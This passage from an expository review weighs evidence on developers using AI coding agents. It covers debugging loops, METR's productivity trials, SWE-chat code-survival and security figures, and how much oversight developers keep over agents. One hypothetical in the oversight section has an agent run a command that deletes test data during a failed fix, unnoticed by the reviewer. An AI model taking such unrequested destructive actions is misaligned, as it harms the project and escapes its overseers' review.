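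The definition of abandonment makes this result hard to apply to debugging loops. A troubled session counted as abandoned only if the model classified it as failed and it contained no new lines of code. In a debugging loop, the agent has normally written several fixes that didn't work, so the session would not count as abandoned whether the developer gave up after the second or the twentieth.

Novices also failed more often in general. When a session hit trouble, 60% of novices still achieved at least partial success, compared with 80% or 81% of users rated intermediate or higher. So about half of the novices' failed sessions produced no code, compared with between a quarter and just over a third of the more experienced users' failed sessions. This relative gap is much smaller than the one between 19% and 5% to 7%.

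Experts' longer persistence isn't enough to show that they persist wisely or that novices quit too early. An expert can tell the agent where to look, which gives the next attempt a better chance, so continuing may be right for an expert and wrong for a novice with the same bug. But a novice who can't repair the code by hand has a worse alternative, which is a reason to try for longer. Novices who leave may be giving up too soon, or they may have realised correctly that they were getting nowhere, and some may have asked a colleague who fixed the problem.

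The low abandonment rate among experts is equally ambiguous, because experts who stayed too long would also have a low rate. Only 15% of the experts' troubled sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, compared with 4% for novices. That measure requires hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code, so it misses many real successes. Anthropic does not report how many attempts the successes took, or how long the experts kept going in the sessions that failed.

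Another weakness of the expertise ratings is that they come from the same transcripts as the outcomes. The model based its ratings partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a capable developer who had a bad session might look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, month and estimated value, but that doesn't remove the problem.

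In the same data, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Developers may need fewer repairs because the code is better, or the agent may now fix more of its own mistakes while it is still building something. Either could be true without the remaining debugging loops becoming shorter. The number of fixing sessions may not even have fallen, since people also used the agent more for other work. Writing and data analysis, for example, grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions. If the total number of sessions had grown by 74%, a constant number of fixing sessions would have fallen from 33% to 19% of the total.

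In a laboratory study, *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked 21 students and five professional developers to build a web page with ChatGPT, with no time limit. In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 26 said they had wanted to give up on ChatGPT at some point. The researchers checked these answers against recordings of the sessions and describe all 17 as having abandoned ChatGPT, although their statistical analysis measures only whether someone wanted to give up at least once. Seven others kept going and accepted results they found unsatisfactory.

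Some participants gave up on ChatGPT quickly. One professional decided after two exchanges that it had not produced a good fix, stopped prompting and was editing by hand within three minutes. Another participant stopped after five exchanges because they couldn't describe what they wanted, and then worked without ChatGPT for about 19 minutes. A third felt that further attempts meant "wasting time on something that doesn't work". These people were not trapped by escalating commitment, because they weighed the effort of another prompt against its likely benefit.

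An unhelpful answer raised the odds of a developer abandoning ChatGPT about elevenfold compared with a helpful one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the probability rises by a smaller factor. A developer with a 20% chance of abandoning ChatGPT after a helpful answer would have a 73% chance after an unhelpful one.

Each additional prompt, however, was associated with 17% lower odds of abandonment. Escalation of commitment could explain this, but so could the fact that people who abandon ChatGPT stop sending prompts. The analysis also repeated each person's single answer about giving up for every part of the task, so its 302 observations contain only 26 separate outcomes, and both figures are less certain than they appear.

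Tie and colleagues found no significant link between giving up on ChatGPT and how much of the web page a person completed correctly. Giving up may have been sensible for some people and a mistake for others, and such a small study could easily miss a real difference.

They later repeated the experiment with six professionals using GPT-5.1, who met the same kinds of failure and gave up for similar reasons. Two felt that the results got worse the more they used the model or tried to fix the code. After the model suggested further steps, one of the two also spent more than 20 minutes trying to add animations that the task didn't require. This clearly wasted time, but it began with a distraction rather than a failed fix that the developer refused to give up on.

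Developers can abandon a researcher's practice web page more easily than a broken checkout page that customers are using. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working with a coding agent on 33 issues sent it 269 prompts, about eight per issue. They were satisfied with the final patch for 16 issues and abandoned four. A prompt can also be a question or a request for the next step, so the average doesn't show how many failed fixes the developers tolerated before they stopped.

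### What would have happened otherwise

None of these records shows what would have happened if the developer had stopped. As in the web-shop session, the developer could have been right to keep trying or could have kept trying too long, and the log would look the same. Which is true depends on how long the alternative would have taken.

The outcome of a session doesn't show whether the developer stopped too late, either. Each attempt in a failed loop may have been worth making given its chance of success at the time, which a single session doesn't show.

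Researchers could pool many sessions and count how often a fourth fix worked after three had failed, but this would not solve the problem, because the count would include only developers who chose to try again. In an invented example, 100 developers reach a third failure. Forty have a promising lead and continue, and 12 of them succeed. The other 60 have no lead and stop, but would have had a 5% chance if they had continued. The logged success rate for the fourth attempt is 30%, while the average chance for the whole group was 15%. A developer with no lead who relied on the 30% figure would keep trying when they should stop.

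The opposite error is also possible. If the best developers leave early because they can quickly repair the code themselves, those who remain may write poorer prompts, and the recorded success rate will understate how often the developers who left would have succeeded by continuing. Nobody can tell from the logs alone which error is larger.

The logs also end when a developer leaves the session, so they don't show how long the manual repair took. Even a careful comparison between developers who stopped and developers who continued would therefore lack repair times for those who stopped. Researchers could recover some of these times from the project's history, if the developer committed the repair soon afterwards and mentioned the bug.

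An accidental interruption could provide a fairer comparison. Suppose an outage cuts some developers off from the assistant just after their third failed fix, while others at the same point keep their access. Researchers could record how long each group takes to get the bug fixed by any means. If the developers who lost the assistant finish sooner, the others were persisting too long. A usage limit would work less well, because developers with the hardest bugs send the most requests and so reach it first.

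## Do failing fixes cost time, and can developers tell? Evidence from trials

Session records don't show how long a task would have taken without AI, but a randomised trial can estimate it. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a large enough difference in time or output is probably due to the tools. The trials described here can show whether AI saves time overall and whether developers notice. But none of them randomised whether a developer made another attempt after a failed fix, so they provide only indirect evidence about debugging loops.

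### Experienced developers in early 2025

The best-known trial comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

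Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use it as much or as little as they liked. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

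Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. That figure comes from the model

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F

where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect of AI is e^β − 1. Without the adjustment for F, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers had also expected those tasks to be slightly harder.

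Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, while the developer believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

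The developers reported their own working times. Where screen recordings were available, the recorded times showed almost the same slowdown as the reported ones, 25% against 24%. So people can apparently log their hours accurately and still misjudge how many hours a tool has saved them.

The developers were also better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they had expected it to save less. So a developer may know which of two bugs suits the assistant better and still overestimate its chances of fixing each one.

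This result is now historical, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to later models, smaller projects or unfamiliar code. The developers knew their projects deeply, which made them fast without AI and probably contributed to the slowdown.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, to within about ten seconds, and analysed 84 of those hours, covering 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the AI's output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

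Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. After rejecting one, they sometimes tried again with a different prompt and sometimes gave up. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code himself. Another, who had never written a certain kind of test, got a working one on the third request. Calling the first developer too persistent and the second sensible would be judging both by how things turned out.

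Labellers of the recordings noted when a developer rejected AI code and when they were using AI to fix a bug, but had no label for trying again after a fix failed. Researchers could perhaps reconstruct debugging loops from the order of the labels, but Becker and colleagues do not report a count of them.

Long loops may also be missing from the data. The labellers began with the shortest recordings, so the longest sessions were the least likely to be labelled. The developers dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. If a developer spent an afternoon on failed fixes and then shelved the bug, that time would not be included in the 19% figure.

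### Over-persistence without sunk costs

Becker and colleagues note that their result is odd because nobody had to use AI. A developer who wanted to work fast and noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The researchers suggest that the developers overused AI because they thought it was helping.

The same mistake could prolong a debugging loop. In the earlier invented example, each attempt takes 10 minutes and a manual repair takes 60, so another attempt is worth the time only if its chance of success is at least 16.7%. The third attempt has a 12.5% chance, so the developer should stop after two failures.

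Suppose the developer misjudges time as badly as METR's participants did, mistaking 119 minutes with AI for 80. A 10-minute attempt then seems to take 6.7 minutes, so the threshold appears to be 6.7/60, or 11.2%, and the third attempt looks worthwhile. A developer who times the attempts correctly but overestimates the manual repair at 90 minutes reaches the same wrong conclusion.

A colleague who took over the session with the same beliefs would also make the third attempt, even though they had lost nothing, so this is over-persistence without a sunk-cost effect.

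Experience may not correct the mistake, because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand. In the trial, developers showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI, but one person is not much evidence.

The trial does not show that developers misjudge time in debugging loops. Each developer gave a single estimate for the whole study after it ended. Nobody asked them during a failed fix how long the last attempt had taken, so applying the error for whole tasks to a single attempt is an assumption.

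Some developers may also have cared about more than speed. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A developer who knowingly accepts ten extra minutes for easier work is not making a mistake, but a preference for easier work doesn't explain why the participants thought they had saved time. Some also said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was useful.

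### METR's second experiment

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Its estimates are in the opposite direction, but they are much less reliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers no longer wanted to take part because it meant doing some of their work without AI.

METR (2026) collected data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimates that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. In the first trial, developers took 19% more time with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% more.

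Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed also said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial measures a saving of only 14%.

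METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while a coding agent ran.

METR believes, based on its conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it regards the new data as very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of today's tools.

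Better tools probably make more retries worthwhile. But the second experiment can't show whether developers have become better at deciding when to stop, and those most attached to AI, whose decisions might be the most interesting, often chose not to take part.

### METR's later estimates

METR's later work uses other kinds of evidence, some of which shows how failed attempts can distort an estimate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People can finish many more tasks without adding much value if the extra tasks were not worth doing before.

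METR doubts that the answers are accurate, partly because of the gap between belief and measurement in its own first trial. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking their estimates were closer to the truth because they knew about that gap, but they may have overcorrected.

In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. These estimates were roughly 1.5 to 13 times the time staff had spent, depending on the person. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on the actual speedup.

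One reason for caution is that the model tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it could miss that a new session was a retry of a failed one. Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix by hand. A developer spends 20 minutes on it in one session, leaves without comment, and fixes it in another 20-minute session. The developer has done 60 minutes of work in 40, a speedup of 1.5 times. If the model credits each session with the full fix, it counts 120 minutes of work in 40, a speedup of three times, so the failed attempt makes AI look more useful than it was.

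Two more recent METR publications, neither of them a randomised trial, concern Anthropic as a whole. Kwa (2026) modelled what an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

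### Company experiments that found higher output

Three older company trials found a benefit from AI, while METR's first trial found a slowdown. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined the three company trials, which took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers using GitHub Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, so there is fairly clear evidence of a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Less experienced developers gained more and were more likely to adopt the tool.

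The company trials took place in 2022 and 2023 and, according to InfoQ (2024), used a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5. They came before METR's trial, although the journal article about them is newer. Better models therefore can't explain their more favourable result, but other differences might.

| | Becker and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 experienced open-source contributors | 4,867 employees of three companies |
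| Main tool | Editor with AI chat and agent | Code completion |
| What chance decided | Whether a task allowed AI | Which developers got access |
| Outcome | Time to finish a task chosen in advance | Completed pull requests per week |
| Result with AI | 19% more time | 26% more completed |

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Becker and colleagues object to measures like pull request counts because developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into more pieces. But a weekly count has an advantage over METR's average, which leaves out abandoned tasks. A developer who loses a day to a bug and then gives up will probably complete fewer pull requests that week.

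The company trials reveal little about debugging loops mainly because they tested a code completion tool. It suggests the next lines while the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them but can't tell the tool that a fix has failed. The registry entry that Peng (2024) filed under the same title lists builds and build success among the outcomes. A build turns source code into a runnable program, so more failed builds might indicate more trial and error, but they wouldn't show whether the developer should have stopped.

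A more recent study also covers coding agents, though without random assignment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output. Chen and Stratton attribute this shortfall, for agents, to a bottleneck in code review. Time saved in coding can therefore be lost in review, and a trial that times only the coding would not capture that loss.

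### A trial of bug fixing

The trial closest to a debugging loop is *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, because its participants only fixed bugs. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work with GPT-4o mini or without AI. Ten people took part with AI and 15 without. They had up to two hours to correct nine faulty programs written in Eiffel, a programming language in which code includes a precise statement of what it should do. Participants submitted each fix to a program that tried to prove mathematically that the code met that statement, instead of running tests.

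The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. AI seemed to help somewhat with the easier tasks, but nobody using it solved the hardest one. Beginners did better with AI, but experienced programmers did worse.

The researchers did no detailed statistical analysis because the groups were so small. Everyone in the group without AI turned up, but four of the 14 people assigned to use it did not. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, far less capable than the ones developers use now. The trial is therefore better evidence of how a debugging loop can go wrong than of how often that happens today.

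The "hallucination loop" described earlier typically occurred on the two hardest tasks, for which the AI could not produce a correct fix. Only ten of the 24 screen recordings could contain such a loop, because the other 14 show people working without AI. The researchers say they saw it in a number of sessions but don't give a figure. They also worry that participants spent far too much time on useless approaches in tasks they never solved. The prover clearly rejected each bad fix, so these participants kept going even though they could see it had failed.

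But the average number of prompts was small, at 2.8 for solved tasks and 3.6 for unsolved ones. The difference doesn't show over-persistence either, because unsolved tasks normally take more prompts when no success ends them sooner. For example, someone who always gives up after four failed prompts will average four on unsolved tasks and fewer on solved ones, unless every success comes on the fourth prompt.

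Prompts also don't record some attempts. When a suggested fix failed, some participants made small changes to it without any clear reasoning and kept resubmitting it to the prover. They were stuck much like someone typing "still not working", but they were not asking the AI anything. Others stopped using the AI altogether, typically after two difficult and unsuccessful sessions.

Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) found similar problems in an early laboratory study comparing Copilot with ordinary autocomplete. Some of the 24 participants ran out of time while debugging. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* reports that people using Copilot were less successful at completing tasks accurately but liked having code to start from, even though it sometimes led them into "debugging rabbit holes". Starr and Storey also summarise the study as showing that Copilot made it easier to get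 started and harder to troubleshoot.

This evidence is dated because Copilot has changed a great deal since 2022. Running out of time also doesn't prove that someone persisted too long, since trying another repair can be the best option left near a deadline.

### What a trial would need to randomise

An average time effect can't show whether developers stop too late, because very different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose ten bugs would each take an hour by hand. In one team, nine take 50 minutes with AI, and the tenth takes 264 minutes because the developer gets stuck in a debugging loop. In another team, every bug takes about 71 minutes with AI because the developers tidy up code that worked on the first attempt. Both teams take 19% longer than they would by hand.

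The first team could have taken 10% less time than by hand if the developer had abandoned the loop after 30 minutes and then fixed the bug in an hour. The second team couldn't have saved time this way because it had no loop to abandon. An average saving doesn't show whether failing fixes wasted time either, since a team can save time overall and still waste hours on a few bugs.

The results of METR's first trial look more like the second team's. Tasks took longer with AI at nearly every point in the distribution. METR's method also compares logarithms of time, which gives very long tasks less influence. The same method would show a saving of about 2% for the first team instead of a 19% slowdown. A few extremely long debugging loops are therefore unlikely to explain METR's result, although shorter ones spread over many tasks may have contributed.

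To test whether developers stop using the assistant at the right time, researchers would have to randomize them at the moment they decide. After a developer reports a third failed fix, researchers could randomly either let them choose whether to keep using the assistant or require them to continue without it. They would measure how much of the developer's own time it takes to reach a correct fix and count the bugs that nobody solves. If the developers who had to stop using the assistant finish sooner on average and solve as many bugs, the others are persisting too long. A third group could make exactly one more attempt with the assistant before switching, which would show how much a fourth attempt helps or hurts on average across all developers, including those who would have stopped.

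This experiment would not reveal why people continue. To test for a sunk-cost effect, researchers could slow down the assistant for some developers, so that the same three failures take 40 minutes instead of 10. The other developers could first spend half an hour on unrelated work, so that both groups are about equally tired. The researchers would then tell everyone that further attempts will be quick. If the developers who lost 40 minutes to the bug are more likely to continue, the lost time is probably influencing them.

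Researchers need to test misjudgement separately, which they could do by showing half the developers how long they have spent on the bug and how often the assistant succeeds after three failures. If these developers stop asking the assistant for fixes earlier and finish sooner than the others, poor estimates were part of the problem.

Such trials would need many developers, because most sessions end before a third failed fix. Researchers could choose bugs that they know the assistant will fail to fix several times, but those bugs would be less typical of ordinary work. Recruitment might be easier than in METR's second experiment, because developers would lose much less by giving up the assistant on one bug it has already failed to fix three times than by giving it up for half of their tasks.

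## Does review get worse? Evidence from acceptance, revision and code review

No study appears to have measured how many faults developers catch after different numbers of failed fixes. Researchers have measured related things, such as how much AI-written code developers keep, how often they interrupt an agent, how closely they review proposed changes and how well they understand the result. Several of these studies found that people checked less as they used AI more, but the studies rarely separate the effect of failed fixes from the effects of experience, workload or better code.

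### Acceptance and code survival

Early research on acceptance was about code completion. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* (Ziegler et al., 2024) compared Copilot's telemetry with developers' ratings of their own productivity. Acceptance rate matched those ratings better than measures of how long the accepted code lasted did. Acceptance rate is therefore a useful sign of whether developers feel helped, but they can feel productive while accepting faulty code.

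Mozannar and colleagues found that developers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions from a code completion model, as reported in *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues suspect that agents' work takes longer to verify, but they could not measure this in their experiment.

Newer evidence comes from the September 2026 version of *SWE-chat*, which contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. It links conversations with coding agents to the code that developers committed, and records which lines the agent wrote. It has two measures of how much of the agent's code lasted:

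code survival = agent lines committed / agent lines present when the agent finished

coding efficiency = agent lines committed / all lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced

Code survival was 65.4%, and coding efficiency was 59.4%. Debugging loops affect the two measures differently. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a fix, each replacing the previous 40 lines with 40 new ones, and the developer commits the last version unchanged. Code survival is 100%, but coding efficiency is 40/240, or 17%. In the web-shop session, the agent left parts of its failed fixes in the code and the developer approved everything. Code survival there would also be 100%, partly because the developer kept lines that should have been removed.

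*SWE-chat* divides sessions into three modes by who wrote the committed code. In human-only sessions, the agent wrote none of it but helped in other ways, such as explaining existing code. In vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99%, and collaborative sessions fall in between. This definition of vibe coding doesn't depend on how closely the developer reviewed the code, so someone who reads every line and finds nothing to change still counts as a vibe coder.

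| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Code survival | Not applicable | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Security findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Security findings fixed per 1,000 added lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

More of the agent's code survived in vibe coding sessions than in collaborative ones. *SWE-chat* notes that the agent's work may have suited the request better, or that developers may have looked at it less closely.

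Vibe coders deleted about 27% of the lines the agent wrote, so they did not accept everything. These were mostly real rejections. In 92 of the 100 deletions that the researchers examined from across the dataset, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. But deleting code doesn't show that a developer reviewed it, since someone can delete a whole file unread because the page still doesn't work.

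The survival figures are probably too high, because a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely doesn't commit the log, so the session never enters the dataset. The dataset therefore likely omits debugging loops that end with the developer discarding everything and fixing the bug by hand. Some of these developers may have been especially careful reviewers.

### Pushback and security findings

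Developers in *SWE-chat* pushed back on what the agent did in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The pushback rate was similar in every coding mode, so developers who left all the coding to the agent objected about as often as those who wrote some of the code. A language model classified the developer as an "expert nitpicker", someone who corrects the agent meticulously while keeping the same goal, in 36.7% of vibe-coding sessions.

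This is good evidence that vibe coders pay attention to the outcome, but weaker evidence that they read the code. A message like "discount gone" counts as pushback, and a developer can write it after looking only at the page. Pushback also stops when the symptom disappears, which is when the developer in the web shop needs to start reading the code. Developers might make up for some of this by asking the assistant to check its own results, but in the editor chats that Tang and colleagues classified, they did so less often than they asked for explanations.

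The security results are more worrying. *SWE-chat* ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of weakness, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, almost four times the human-only rate. At these rates, about one in 15 vibe-coded changes of 140 lines, the size of the web shop change, would introduce a finding, compared with about one in 60 human-only changes. Semgrep would probably miss the flaw in the web shop, since checking a discount code only once breaks the shop's rules rather than a general security rule.

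This gap could exist even if developers reviewed agent-written code as well as their own, because the agent's code may contain more flaws to begin with. The collaborative sessions give some reason to think that developers' involvement in writing the code matters too. If the agent wrote half the lines in a typical collaborative commit, and its lines had the vibe-coding rate while the human-written lines had the human-only rate, there would be about 0.30 findings per 1,000 lines. The actual rate was 0.15. Developers who write part of the code may catch more of the agent's mistakes, or they may keep the security-sensitive parts for themselves.

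The rate across all modes was 0.13, close to the human-only rate. If the three modes make up the whole, vibe-coded commits must have supplied less than 6% of the scanned lines, even though they account for 41% of sessions. A few very large human-only commits, perhaps containing copied or generated files, may have lowered the human-only rate. These figures also don't separate code that took many attempts from code that worked the first time.

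### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers also oversee an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

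Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The view that oversight changes form would predict this pattern, but Anthropic observed it as users gained experience, not as they faced repeated failure.

Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than careful monitoring. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. These categories come from Claude's own reading of the sessions. People who distrust the agent or find it unhelpful may also have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so some of the apparent effect of experience may be a difference between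 those who stay and those who leave.

Anthropic and *SWE-chat* differ on how much Claude Code helps with oversight by asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while developers interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on the coding mode. *SWE-chat* calls the difference surprising but doesn't explain it.

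Part of the disagreement may come from the people studied. Anthropic drew on all interactive users of Claude Code up to early 2026, while *SWE-chat* covers open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, mostly later that year. The two studies may also count questions differently. *SWE-chat* appears to count uses of a special tool for asking questions, while Anthropic had Claude classify why it had stopped, which could include a question in an ordinary reply. The disagreement matters for debugging because if an agent rarely asks questions, the developer has to notice when it is working from a wrong diagnosis.

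Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These actions include running commands and reading files, and their effects may never appear in the code. For example, a reviewer reading the final 140 lines would not see that a command had deleted test data during the third failed fix.

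Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger may not make developers more careful, but another possible explanation is that heavy users hear of more incidents and also face more requests. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers online and asked them about their own habits, so the 61% is not an estimate for developers in general.

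### What developers say about their own checking

Self-reports of how carefully people review AI-generated code vary widely. In METR's first trial (Becker and colleagues), 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running the code. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey about vibe coding, about 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it.

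The studies' questions aren't equivalent, since someone may run code first and read it later, or check it without reading every line. The participants also differ. Becker and colleagues, for example, studied developers who were responsible for large projects they knew well. There is therefore no single normal level of review to compare with review during a debugging loop.

Careful reading does seem to matter. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, people who read code more carefully were less likely to report accepting code that later turned out to contain a bug. The correlation was −0.53, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more of one always goes with less of the other. Careful readers were also much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). But participants rated their own care and their own mistakes, and people who think of themselves as careful may remember fewer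 mistakes.

*From Prompting to Verification* comes closest to connecting repeated attempts with weaker checking. When something went wrong, less experienced participants relied more on prompting again and were more often confused by the code. They also checked generated code less often and less consistently. The survey compared different people, not the same person before and after a run of failures, so it can't show that prompting again makes people check less carefully. Inexperience could produce both habits on its own, because someone who can't read the code has little choice but to ask for another fix and can't check the result properly.

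### Reviewing proposed changes

In most teams, a change also needs approval from a colleague, who usually wasn't part of the debugging loop and may not know how many fixes failed. If the colleague's reviews get worse, the developer's fatigue or relief is a poor explanation.

Awan compared 669 developers across 103 projects before and after coding agents became active there. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. A simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the agents, but Awan also followed 228 developers in projects without agent activity, using a method called difference-in-differences. It calculates

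effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the averages before and after in the projects with agents, and C₁ and C₂ are the averages in the control projects.

In an invented example, reviewers in projects that adopt agents average 2.0 comments per review before adoption and 1.4 afterwards. In the control projects, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.2. Both averages fall by 0.6, so the estimated effect of the agents is −0.6 − (−0.6), or zero. If the control average had fallen only to 1.6, the estimate would be −0.6 − (−0.2), or −0.4. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agents, though they can start at different levels.

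In Awan's data, the control developers' reviews changed in similar ways. Awan concludes that the decline in review reflects wider trends in software development rather than the arrival of agents. The clearest effects of agents were improvements. Descriptions of proposed changes became 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved somewhat. But agents can write descriptions and tests, so these improvements don't necessarily mean that people took more care.

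Some projects in the control group may also have used AI. A project can have no visible agent activity even though its developers use an assistant in their editors or review code that a colleague wrote with one. If so, the wider trend could be partly due to AI, and subtracting it would hide some of the effect. Awan's result is still a strong reason not to attribute every decline in review to coding agents.

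Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, reach a different conclusion from the same collection of agent-written pull requests. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests and who together completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's period to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time between a request being opened and being reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a longer queue rather than slower reading.

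Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving agents' work. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the researchers take as a sign of falling effort. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has fewer problems to write about, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if every review were equally careful. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and they acknowledge that higher approval could be reasonable if the code improved.

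Their comparison with human-written changes points the opposite way from Awan's controls. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written ones rose. Yu and colleagues infer that reviewers became more lenient only towards agents. However, the monthly comparison does not follow the same reviewers. Agents may also have taken over the simpler changes, leaving people with harder ones that reviewers were more likely to question. The two studies leave it uncertain whether agents made reviewers more permissive.

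A high volume of pull requests can also reduce human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

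The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a human comment therefore fell from about 44% to 31%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

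The share of changes that the company later undid didn't rise noticeably, and neither did the number of fixes after merging. This is mildly reassuring, but a flaw that affects only parcels going abroad may stay unnoticed for months, and a company can fix it without undoing the original change. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how AI affected output, but they report the overall trends in review only descriptively. Those trends show that the company had more code than its people could review, but not that reviewers would have done worse with the same workload or that failed fixes played a part.

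### Understanding the code

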